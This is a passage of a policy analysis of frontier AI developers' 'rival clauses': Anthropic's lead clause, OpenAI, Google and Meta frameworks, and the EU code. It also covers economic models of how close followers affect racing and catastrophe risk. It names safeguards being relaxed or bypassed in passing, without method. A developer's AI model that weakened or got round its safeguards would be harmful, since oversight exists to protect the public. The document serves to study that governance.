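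Even when no delay is required, Anthropic must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with other companies' if it thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from those companies. It must also explain how much the comparison influenced its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. These requirements are useful checks on weak justifications, but they can lead to a delay only if someone with a vote wants one.

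### Whether the lead clause applied in November 2026

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic's first amended prospectus had warned only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic did not think it was close to that. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected, that AI's contribution to research could plausibly explain and that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which together make

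3 × 3 = 9

times as much effective training. Twice the pace means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. This is a demanding test, and doubling the output of each researcher would not necessarily pass it.

The policy requires a highly capable model, but Anthropic based its announcement on the overall pace of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. The clause also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so this condition was probably met if the expected models were near. Anthropic did not say which models it meant or when they would arrive.

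Earlier evidence was close to the threshold. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July to make clear that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It may have had good reasons, since it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But a company that can redefine the threshold shortly before reaching it has considerable control over when its own duty applies.

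The condition that there be **no competitor close behind** almost certainly wasn't met. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was only about 3 points behind Anthropic's best model that month. Released models are only a rough guide to what companies are developing, but Amodei addressed the gap more directly on 30 November, when he wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported by Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would be hard to hold that view and also have clear evidence that nobody else would soon follow.

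The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If there are n rivals, and each independently has a probability p of soon developing a highly capable model, the probability that none will is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of four rivals has a 10% chance of being close, the chance that none of them is close is about 66%, which few people would call clear evidence. To be 90% sure that none was close, Anthropic would need to put each rival's chance below about 2.6%. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they aren't, because rivals use similar methods and chips. Even so, uncertainty about any one rival can be enough to keep the condition from being met. Anthropic also doesn't define "competitor" or "soon". If "soon" means six months, some Chinese developers might count as well.

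**A significant lead.** Anthropic needs clear evidence to start the delay but only a change of belief to end it. The delay also shortens the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic leads by G months, considers any lead above s months significant, and its rivals keep their pace, the delay can last at most

G − s months.

With a four-month lead and a two-month minimum, Anthropic would have two months to make its safety case. If the necessary work took five months, the duty would lapse before the work was finished. The clause therefore works best for a company with a long lead and a safety problem it can fix quickly. If early warnings suggest that a model is hard to control, the problem may well take longer to fix.

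On this evidence, the lead clause did not require Anthropic to delay in November, but the company delayed anyway. Lotz reported that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before research on more capable models can use any model that advances the frontier. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was also pausing general releases of new advanced models.

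In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even when the policy did not require it. The November delay is good evidence that the company will sometimes slow down with rivals close behind. But outsiders could not have used the clause to demand the delay, and could not use it to object if Anthropic ended the delay tomorrow, so the delay is weak evidence that the clause works.

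Stronger evidence about rivals would make the clause more useful. Amodei wants every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's. One organisation with access to several companies could report whether each expected to cross a common threshold within a set period, such as six months, without revealing how it would do so. If all the others said no, Anthropic would have the clear evidence it needs. Public statements would be a poor substitute, because a rival could claim to be close to the threshold to keep Anthropic from slowing down or to impress investors.

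### What other policies do

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition is easier to check than Anthropic's because releases are public, whereas Anthropic has to forecast what its rivals will develop.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than, presumably, the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. The public announcement is the most valuable condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has complied. OpenAI itself judges what counts as a meaningful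 increase in risk.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking skills and safeguards that were easy to bypass, looks like the kind of release that might have allowed an adjustment in September 2026. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", which it had never given a model before, and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

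By then, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, but the April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version as of early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for documenting safety before each frontier training run continues, and the company was still "working on a framework" for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranged safeguards by stage from research to public release. Neither document settles whether OpenAI will keep the rival clause. If OpenAI requires a safety case for every run, it will have to decide whether a competitor's recklessness can make a weak case acceptable.

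The clause also covers only OpenAI's voluntary commitments. The company has a separate document for its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law. A competitor's behaviour might let OpenAI relax a voluntary commitment, but it would not excuse a breach of the Act.

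Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. Google said its protections would reduce society's risk only if other relevant organisations had similar ones, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025, a model reached the "critical" level, at which Meta would stop development, if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce that risk. The word "uniquely" made the classification depend on what rivals had already released. If Meta was the first to build a model that could guide such an attack, and could not reduce the risk, it had to stop. If a competitor had already released one, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack, although it was just as dangerous. This is close to a match-but-not-exceed rule for one kind of harm,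 and a company could follow it while several equally dangerous models went on sale.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets more careful rules for comparing models. A company that signs the code can skip some work, notably independent outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe" to a reference model or safer. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the company must foresee no materially different dangers. A recent reference model must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which in practice means it built that model or has access to everything it needs, including the weights.

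Anthropic could therefore compare a new Claude model with an older one, but could hardly use GPT-6.2 Astra, whose weights it can't inspect. This restriction is sensible because outsiders can't tell from test scores whether a rival's release was safe. Test scores are enough for a matching rule, which depends on what the public can already get.

The code is more lenient about protecting models from theft. It exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can download a more capable one, for much the same reason that the AI Diffusion Rule has its exemption.

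| Policy | What has to be true of others | Effect on the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival is close, or all close rivals are careful | Must delay if its safety case or safeguards fall short |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own, under four conditions |
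| Google, 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt its own |
| Meta, 2025 | Something else already enables the same attack | Need not treat its model as critical |
| EU code, 2025 | A well-understood reference model has acceptable risks | May skip some checks on a similar model |

### Whether one company should hold back alone

Anthropic defends its clause by arguing, as it often has, that safety is a collective problem and that if a careful company stands aside, the least careful will be in front. In June 2026, it argued similarly against pausing alone, Quartz (2026) reported, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It thought a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop on terms they could verify.

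Karnofsky adds that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He hoped that companies' practices would serve as a minimum for regulation if governments became willing to act, and that they might be the best practices available if governments did not. Some readers found this hard to reconcile with his earlier writing, which described companies delaying AI, if needed, until protections were ready. He replied that he had generally discussed escape clauses too. Both sides have a point, but a reader who saw the promise in a company's policy and missed the exception would have expected a pause.

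The defence is strongest against a long pause by a company that is more careful than the rivals that would overtake it. Any company can believe it is more careful, which is a good reason not to let companies judge this for themselves. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its six-week delay suggests that a leading company can withstand at least a short pause, although Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei limits the collective argument, because he wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he did not make this conditional on its rivals stopping too.

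Most safeguards, however, don't require a company to pause. It can filter dangerous requests, guard its weights and monitor its own systems while it continues to train models. These measures cost money and drive away some customers, but they rarely let a rival take the lead, so the collective argument gives little reason to relax them. Anthropic seems to agree, since it keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do.

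The objection to rival clauses is that developers can use one another as an excuse. Suppose developers A and B are both a month from a highly capable model, and each has promised to delay if no rival is close. Neither has to delay, and neither is acting in bad faith, because each can truthfully say the other is close. Each might have paused without a close rival.

Small additions to risk also accumulate. If a careless developer creates 100 units of risk and five others each relax their safeguards enough to add 10, the total rises by half. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective would keep it from lowering them to the careless developer's level, but it could still lower them most of the way.

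A close follower can free the leader from its duty to wait, even if the follower obeys a match-not-exceed rule perfectly. Anthropic's clause depends on whether a competitor will soon *develop* a comparable model, so a follower that keeps its strongest model off the market still counts as such a competitor. A lag window doesn't prevent this, because it delays the follower's releases but not its training.

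A drafter could reduce the problem by keeping rivals out of decisions about ordinary safeguards and reversing the burden of proof for delays:

"A rival's release may raise the limit on our models' capability, but it never lowers our safeguards against misuse or theft. If we have a model above the research threshold, or expect one within six months, we will delay further training until an independent evaluator accepts our safety case. The delay ends early only if the evaluator finds that a named rival will cross the threshold within three months and has not made a similar promise. If the evaluator cannot tell, we will wait 90 days. We will publish the finding and the rival's name."

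The periods in this clause are invented. Under it, A and B could not excuse each other, because both have made the promise. C has not, so it could still end the delay for both of them by coming close. The 90-day wait would also put a company at a disadvantage even when its suspicions about C were correct, but it keeps ignorance from counting as permission. A company that finds this disadvantage too great should at least say so before it reaches the threshold.

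## Estimating whether close following speeds up the race

A leader reacts to how close its rivals are, so a developer that obeys a match-not-exceed rule can affect the pace of the race even though it never takes the lead. The leader may cut testing or start its next model sooner to stay ahead, or it may decide that an expensive lead isn't worth having if a rival will match it within weeks. Economists have studied both reactions for decades, mostly in other industries, and several have recently built economic models of AI companies.

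### How a follower puts pressure on a leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest argument that followers do harm. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

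Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so it can expect a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to compete, which is the point where these payoffs are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e.

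With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the follower cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower loses both times, so on this account a company can do great harm without leading.

The result depends on the follower being able to overtake the leader. A leader certain that it would never be passed could choose full safety, however small its lead. A match-not-exceed rule gives the leader some of that reassurance, but only about releases. The follower may still be building something stronger in-house, and it can drop the rule. The model also describes a single race with fixed capabilities, so it is better evidence about pressure on safety than about the pace of AI development.

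*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how the pressure on the leader of a patent race depends on the size of its lead. In its model, two firms must complete a number of research steps, and the first to finish gets the patent. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends, so a firm one step behind can draw level before the leader reacts.

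If the follower is two or more steps behind, it gives up and the leader proceeds at the slower, cheaper pace. If the firms are level and near the finish, both go as fast as they can. With a gap of one step, each firm's best strategy is partly random. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader has three steps left. The follower then gives up 89% of the time, but the leader still chooses the fast pace 57% of the time because the follower might catch up. If the patent is worth 40, the leader chooses the fast pace 82% of the time.

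Patent races resemble AI competition in that companies see one another's progress late, but only the winner of a patent race gets paid. A firm that had promised never to pass the leader would therefore have no reason to compete. An AI company can profit well from a model that only equals the best, so it will stay in the market, and the leader can't drive it out by speeding up.

### What British patents show

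In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. Across 354 combinations of industry and year, they compared the strength of competition with the number of patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin.

Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In the preferred estimates, it peaks at a profit margin of about 5%. An industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin about 31% fewer.

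Their explanation is that firms with equally good technology compete away each other's profits, so they have a strong reason to pull ahead. A lagging firm has less to gain from catching up, because it would then face fierce competition. More competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate and discourages lagging ones. The data also supported their prediction that the curve is steeper in industries whose firms have similar levels of technology.

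Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, which would confuse the comparison. Aghion and colleagues addressed this by using privatisations, the European single market and decisions by competition authorities, which changed competition for other reasons. The curve hardly changed. It also kept its shape when they used research spending instead of patents as the measure of innovation, but that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

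The leading American AI companies are about as closely matched as firms get, so the study gives some reason to expect a close follower to push the leader to move faster. But it covers average margins in industries such as steel, cars and brewing, and it can't show how one more close rival would affect a company that already has two.

### When quick matching makes a lead worth less

The opposite effect depends on how long a lead lasts. If a company earns x more per month when it is alone at the top than when it is level, and a rival matches it after L months, a new lead is worth

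L × x.

Suppose x is $100 million. A leader that nobody follows already earns that extra money, so a better model might add only another $20 million a month for a year. The table uses these invented figures to show how much the next model is worth to the leader.

| A rival matches the leader after | Value of the leader's next model |
|---|---|
| Never | $240 million |
| 6 months | $600 million |
| 2 months | $200 million |
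| 1 month | $100 million |

If the model costs $300 million, the leader builds it only when the follower is six months behind, so the leader hurries when the follower is moderately close but relaxes when it is very close. This pattern would change if x were not fixed. When level firms compete hard on price, they earn less, which makes x larger and gives them more reason to pull ahead, as Aghion and colleagues argued.

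A follower that promises a three-month lag window guarantees the leader three months without competition from that follower. The wait gives outsiders time to test the leader's model, but it also makes leading more profitable.

Shops provide a test of whether quick matching discourages the first move. When a shop promises to match any competitor's price, its competitors gain few customers by cutting prices, so they may not bother. Zhuo (2017), in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Guarantee Low Prices?*, examined Amazon's prices before and after two large American chains, Target and Best Buy, promised to match them. Amazon's prices rose by six percentage points, according to *Lowest price and price match guarantees*, a summary of the research by the consumer group CHOICE.

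Petrol stations in Germany seem to have reacted similarly. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, studied a guarantee that Shell introduced for its card holders on 27 May 2015. In the following weeks, stations repeatedly tried to raise prices together, typically by 3 cents at around noon. The researchers compared places with more and fewer Shell stations and found sizeable effects, consistent with the guarantee having helped stations collude.

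Matching need not be exact to have this effect. In *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Pollak found that guarantees letting a seller charge slightly more than the cheapest competitor can also keep prices high if the permitted difference is small enough. Guarantees can sharpen competition as well, but in *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees*, Mamadehussene estimated that their net effect in the market for car tyres was to soften it.

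There is fair evidence that a company hesitates to make a move its rivals will copy at once, but AI developers can't copy each other that quickly. A shop can change a price in minutes, while a developer may need months of work and a great deal of computing power to equal a new model, and the leader keeps its customers in the meantime. A match-not-exceed rule also permits the follower to match without requiring it to, so the leader may gamble that the follower can't. The comparison with shops would be much closer for a feature that rivals can reproduce in a week than for a new generation of models.

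### What models of the AI race add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines several of these forces in one calculation. It models three equal companies passing through a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

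A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. With N companies, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3% a month. A rule that bound all three companies to the same pace would need only 0.25%, because they would no longer be competing over time.

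| Situation | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing, timing matters half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three companies, timing doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

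Adding a third equal competitor shortens the period by almost ten months, which supports the view that close followers speed up the race. But if rivals follow so quickly that arriving early wins little, κ is smaller and the race slows sharply. In the extreme case, every company publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and each bears the full danger its research adds. They then all slow to the common pace. Gan notes that even a short delay in publishing restores some of the competition.

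The sizes of these effects deserve little trust because they depend on the model's assumptions. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, which builds in much of the competitive pressure that the model is then used to measure. Gan also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a starting chance of 25%, removing the prize for speed closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common pace, instead of 91%. If each extra company adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, competitive pressure is strongest with three companies and weaker with four.

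Gan also calculates that if only one of the three companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A company that follows a match-not-exceed rule would probably achieve less, since it can keep its research at full speed. If the company holds back only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up. With three companies, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

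*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) focuses mainly on what the follower does after it catches up. In the paper, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Whenever the stronger model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose the leader slows down and the follower uses the time to draw level. If both firms then advance only as fast as safety research, the leader benefits from having waited and the arrangement can last. If the follower goes on racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety. In one of their examples, slowing down against such a follower is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races even though the difference is small.

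The best theoretical argument for a match-not-exceed rule is that a follower that reliably stops when it draws level may let the leader slow down. Closing the gap quickly may help, because the leader doesn't have to wait as long. But this only works if the follower also stops developing. A company that matches rivals' releases but keeps racing internally looks to the leader like a follower that never stops.

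Whether slowing down can last also depends on the danger. Write α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g for the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below

(1 − g) × (α − β),

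the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between that level and (1 − g) × α, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above the higher level, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. A promise to stop after catching up is most useful in the middle range, where expectations decide the outcome.

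Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, it can cheat and build a lead equal to three months of racing before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend that firms reveal what they have built before they deploy it, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. If two teams mind losing as much as a disaster, and their capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67% when everybody knows. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners but no opportunity to reward restraint. AI companies interact repeatedly, so the later model is a better guide, provided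 they can respond to one another in time.

One model still gives cause for concern, because in it a frontrunner gains much more from taking risks when its lead is small. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, whose chance of winning depends on the gap between them and on how unpredictable the technology is. Racing against a rival that has paused adds a fixed boost to a country's odds. If the unpredictability is 0.1 (an invented value) and racing means accepting a safety level of 0.85, racing raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when the two are level, but only from 95% to 99% when the gap is 0.3.

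People seem to behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study of language models playing the same game, gives the rules. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who went furthest won a prize. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

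Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind drove unsafe development, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain it. An executive with a board and a safety team is in a different position from someone playing for a small prize, and in the game the risk fell on the player who took it rather than on everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that a rival's choices can spread, so a close follower that visibly takes care may calm a leader where a careless one wouldn't.

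### What companies did when rivals caught up

Companies often say that competition has made them move faster, but such statements are weak evidence unless a date or budget also changed. Three episodes at OpenAI show the difference.

| Episode | What people said | What changed | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" | OpenAI released o3-mini four days later | The same release, since OpenAI had planned it for the end of January |
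| Google's Gemini 3, November 2025 | Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff | OpenAI put off advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT, and reportedly moved GPT-5.2 forward within December | A release of GPT-5.2 soon afterwards, since it had been in development for months |
| Safety testing, reported in April 2025 | People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure; OpenAI cited more efficient testing | Some testers had days, when earlier models had allowed months | Some shortening, as companies automated tests and released models more often |

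R1 is the only one of the three cases in which a clear follower caught up. The Chinese company had come close to o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model on general sale, at a much lower price. The launch dates give almost no sign that this sped OpenAI up, although Altman's post sounded like proof that followers speed up leaders. OpenAI had announced its schedule for o3-mini in December 2024, before R1's release, and it kept to that schedule. It released the full o3 model in April, later than it had first suggested. R1 may still have affected prices, or budgets that outsiders couldn't see.

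There is better evidence that OpenAI reacted to Gemini 3. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December and brought it forward. OpenAI also delayed advertising, which had a cost, so the "code red" did change what the company did. The launch probably moved by days or a few weeks. But Google had overtaken OpenAI, which a company following a match-not-exceed rule would not have done, so the episode may overstate how a leader responds to a rival that only draws level.

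The Financial Times's report on testing is the most worrying, because Armstrong and colleagues would predict less testing. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. But GPT-4's abilities and risks were harder to anticipate than those of many later models, and automated tests do save time. To separate these causes from competition, one would have to know whether testers got less time when a rival was close than when it wasn't, for models that were equally new and risky.

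It is just as hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 hurried Anthropic into the general release of a Mythos-class model in June 2026. Anthropic had been waiting for better safeguards and did add them, but a close rival may also have made waiting seem less useful and a greater disadvantage. Both explanations would lead us to expect a release in June, so the date isn't evidence for one over the other.

Judging by these cases, close rivals can probably move a launch by days or weeks and may shorten testing. Nobody has publicly shown that a close rival made a leader develop its next generation of models months sooner. That effect would matter most, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

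### Influence from first or second place

Leading might be worthwhile even if it speeds up the race, provided the leader makes everyone safer. In November 2026, Amodei called this trade-off "a real tension", since a leader has more influence over safety practices but also accelerates the field. He denied that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thought Anthropic's record justified its strategy, since the company had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

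Mowshowitz replied on 2 December that this was a poor trade-off, because Amodei had himself conceded that a lab can have influence from second or joint-first place. He also considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, having Anthropic reach the frontier alongside its rivals offers little reassurance.

The concession matters because it changes what Amodei has to show. He needs more than evidence that Anthropic has influence. Leading is better than following only if

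extra risk removed by influence > extra risk added by speed,

where "extra" means compared with what the same company would do from just behind. Amodei has told readers that both sides of the inequality are above zero, but he hasn't estimated either.

Gan's figures give a rough estimate of the risk added by speeding up the race. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, bringing the end of the dangerous period forward by one month raises that chance by about 2 percentage points. In the 25% scenario, it adds about 1.3 points. So if a company's lead made the whole industry a month faster, its additional influence would have to reduce the risk by one or two points to compensate. These figures are only as reliable as Gan's assumptions, but they show that a small acceleration could cancel out the benefit of a good deal of influence.

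Mowshowitz's view has some historical support. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model was well behind GPT-4. OpenAI, Google and Meta later published their own safety frameworks. Governments were also pressing companies for such documents, notably before the Seoul summit of May 2024, so Anthropic's policy wasn't the only cause. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of other companies adopting something like Anthropic's approach, and it began when Anthropic was a follower.

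On the other side, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably in September 2026 when Amodei proposed slowing the frontier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" by then, which may be why its rivals listened. However, agreeing with an essay commits them to little. Karpf also argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which is a reason to discount the company's account of why the world needs it to lead.

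Amodei's evidence about recruits has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz likes the idea of having recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in there has a reason to praise its practices. Other companies may overestimate how much recruits care, and could lose interest when they find out. A better measure would be whether rivals adopted a practice, kept it for a year and spent money on it, and whether they did so more often when Anthropic was ahead.

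On the present evidence, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about second place. Amodei may be right that leading adds influence, but nobody has shown that it adds enough to make up for the acceleration he admits.

### Data that could settle the size of the effect

Estimating whether close following speeds up the race takes more than launch dates. The sealed records proposed earlier for judging whether a company is responding to a rival or leading would help here too, if they also covered training budgets and the time set aside for safety tests.

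A researcher could then compare projects that compete with a rival's new model with projects at the same company that don't. Suppose that in the month after a rival catches up in coding, a company moves its coding models forward by 10 days on average and its video models by 3. The effect of the rival would be about

10 − 3 = 7 days.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that sped up the whole company, such as a delivery of new chips. But it could mislead if the company moved staff from video to help with coding, so the researcher should record where the staff and computing power came from.

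Measuring an effect of that size would take many launches. If the difference typically varies by 20 days from one case to the next, detecting an average of 7 days with 80% reliability requires about 64 cases. Five American companies produced 18 notable launches in the nine months to August 2026. At that rate, 64 cases would require more than two and a half years of records from all five companies, even if every launch provided a usable comparison. Detecting an average effect of 20 days would require only about eight cases.

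Sudden changes in who is competing could give an answer sooner. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, for reasons unrelated to its rivals' plans. If having a close rival makes companies hurry, some of Anthropic's competitors should have postponed a launch or extended their tests during those 19 days. The period was too short to affect training, but the companies' internal calendars from that month would be valuable evidence of whether it affected launches.

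Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is a longer test, but the results are harder to interpret because the company chose the timing. Its rivals' research budgets for early 2027 would show whether they slowed down, carried on as before or tried to take advantage of the delay. An evaluator working inside several companies could publish the average change in budget without revealing any company's plans.

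The time between finishing a model and releasing it would be the easiest data to collect. Each developer could report how many days its safety testers had with the final version, how many tests they had to drop, and how far ahead of its nearest rival it believed it was. If developers spend less time testing when they believe their lead is smaller, even after accounting for automation and how risky the model is, a follower can't claim to be harmless merely because it never leads.

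## Testing whether every developer could adopt the rule

A match-not-exceed rule lets a single developer stay close to the public frontier without raising it. But if every developer followed the rule, the public frontier would never rise again, however strong their unreleased models became.

### Why universal adoption stops the public frontier

The three developers from the opening example, A, B and C, have released models that score 100, 95 and 80. Each also has a stronger model in-house, scoring 130, 120 and 110 respectively. All three follow the rule with no margin, and each may count its own past releases.

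1. The best released model scores 100, so the public frontier is 100.
2. The next developer to release a model may not exceed the best one already released, so its model scores 100 or less.
3. The public frontier is therefore still 100 after that release.
4. The developer after that faces the same limit, so steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as everyone keeps to the rule.

B and C can catch up by releasing weakened versions of their in-house models. All three then sell models scoring 100, and none can release a better one. The result is the same for any number of developers. A lag window doesn't change it, though a margin would let the frontier rise gradually.

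The proof requires the rule to count only models that were already on sale. Otherwise, A and B could each launch a model scoring 120 on the same morning and cite the other's, raising the frontier by 20 points without either exceeding its rival.

The rule's effect also depends on how it measures capability. Suppose one leading model scores 100 in mathematics and 80 in hacking, and another has the reverse scores, so both average 90. If the rule limits each skill separately, a developer may release a model that scores 100 in both, which lets the best average rise from 90 to 100 but no further. If the rule limits only the average, a developer may release a model that scores 60 in mathematics and 120 in hacking, so a drafter who is worried about hacking should not rely on a limit on the average.

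If every developer adopted the rule, only releases would stop. Company A could still train a model scoring 200, so the gap between what companies have and what outsiders have seen can keep growing. Outsiders would then get little warning if a company dropped the rule.

Now add D, a developer that ignores the rule. Its best released model scores 80, and it gains 10 points a quarter.

| Quarter | D's best release | Most that A, B and C may release | Public frontier |
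|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The freeze lasts two quarters, which is D's initial gap divided by its speed (20 / 10). After that, the public frontier rises at D's pace, although A could have sold a model scoring 130 from the start.

A freeze that covered only American companies might last somewhat longer than the four to eight months by which Chinese models have recently trailed, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill, as the AI Futures Project points out. The group also expects a domestic slowdown to leave Chinese developers with worse algorithms to steal, but a matching rule wouldn't have that effect because research inside the American companies would continue.

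The rule therefore either relies on somebody else to lead or amounts to a moratorium on better public models that nobody has declared.

### Whether that is an objection

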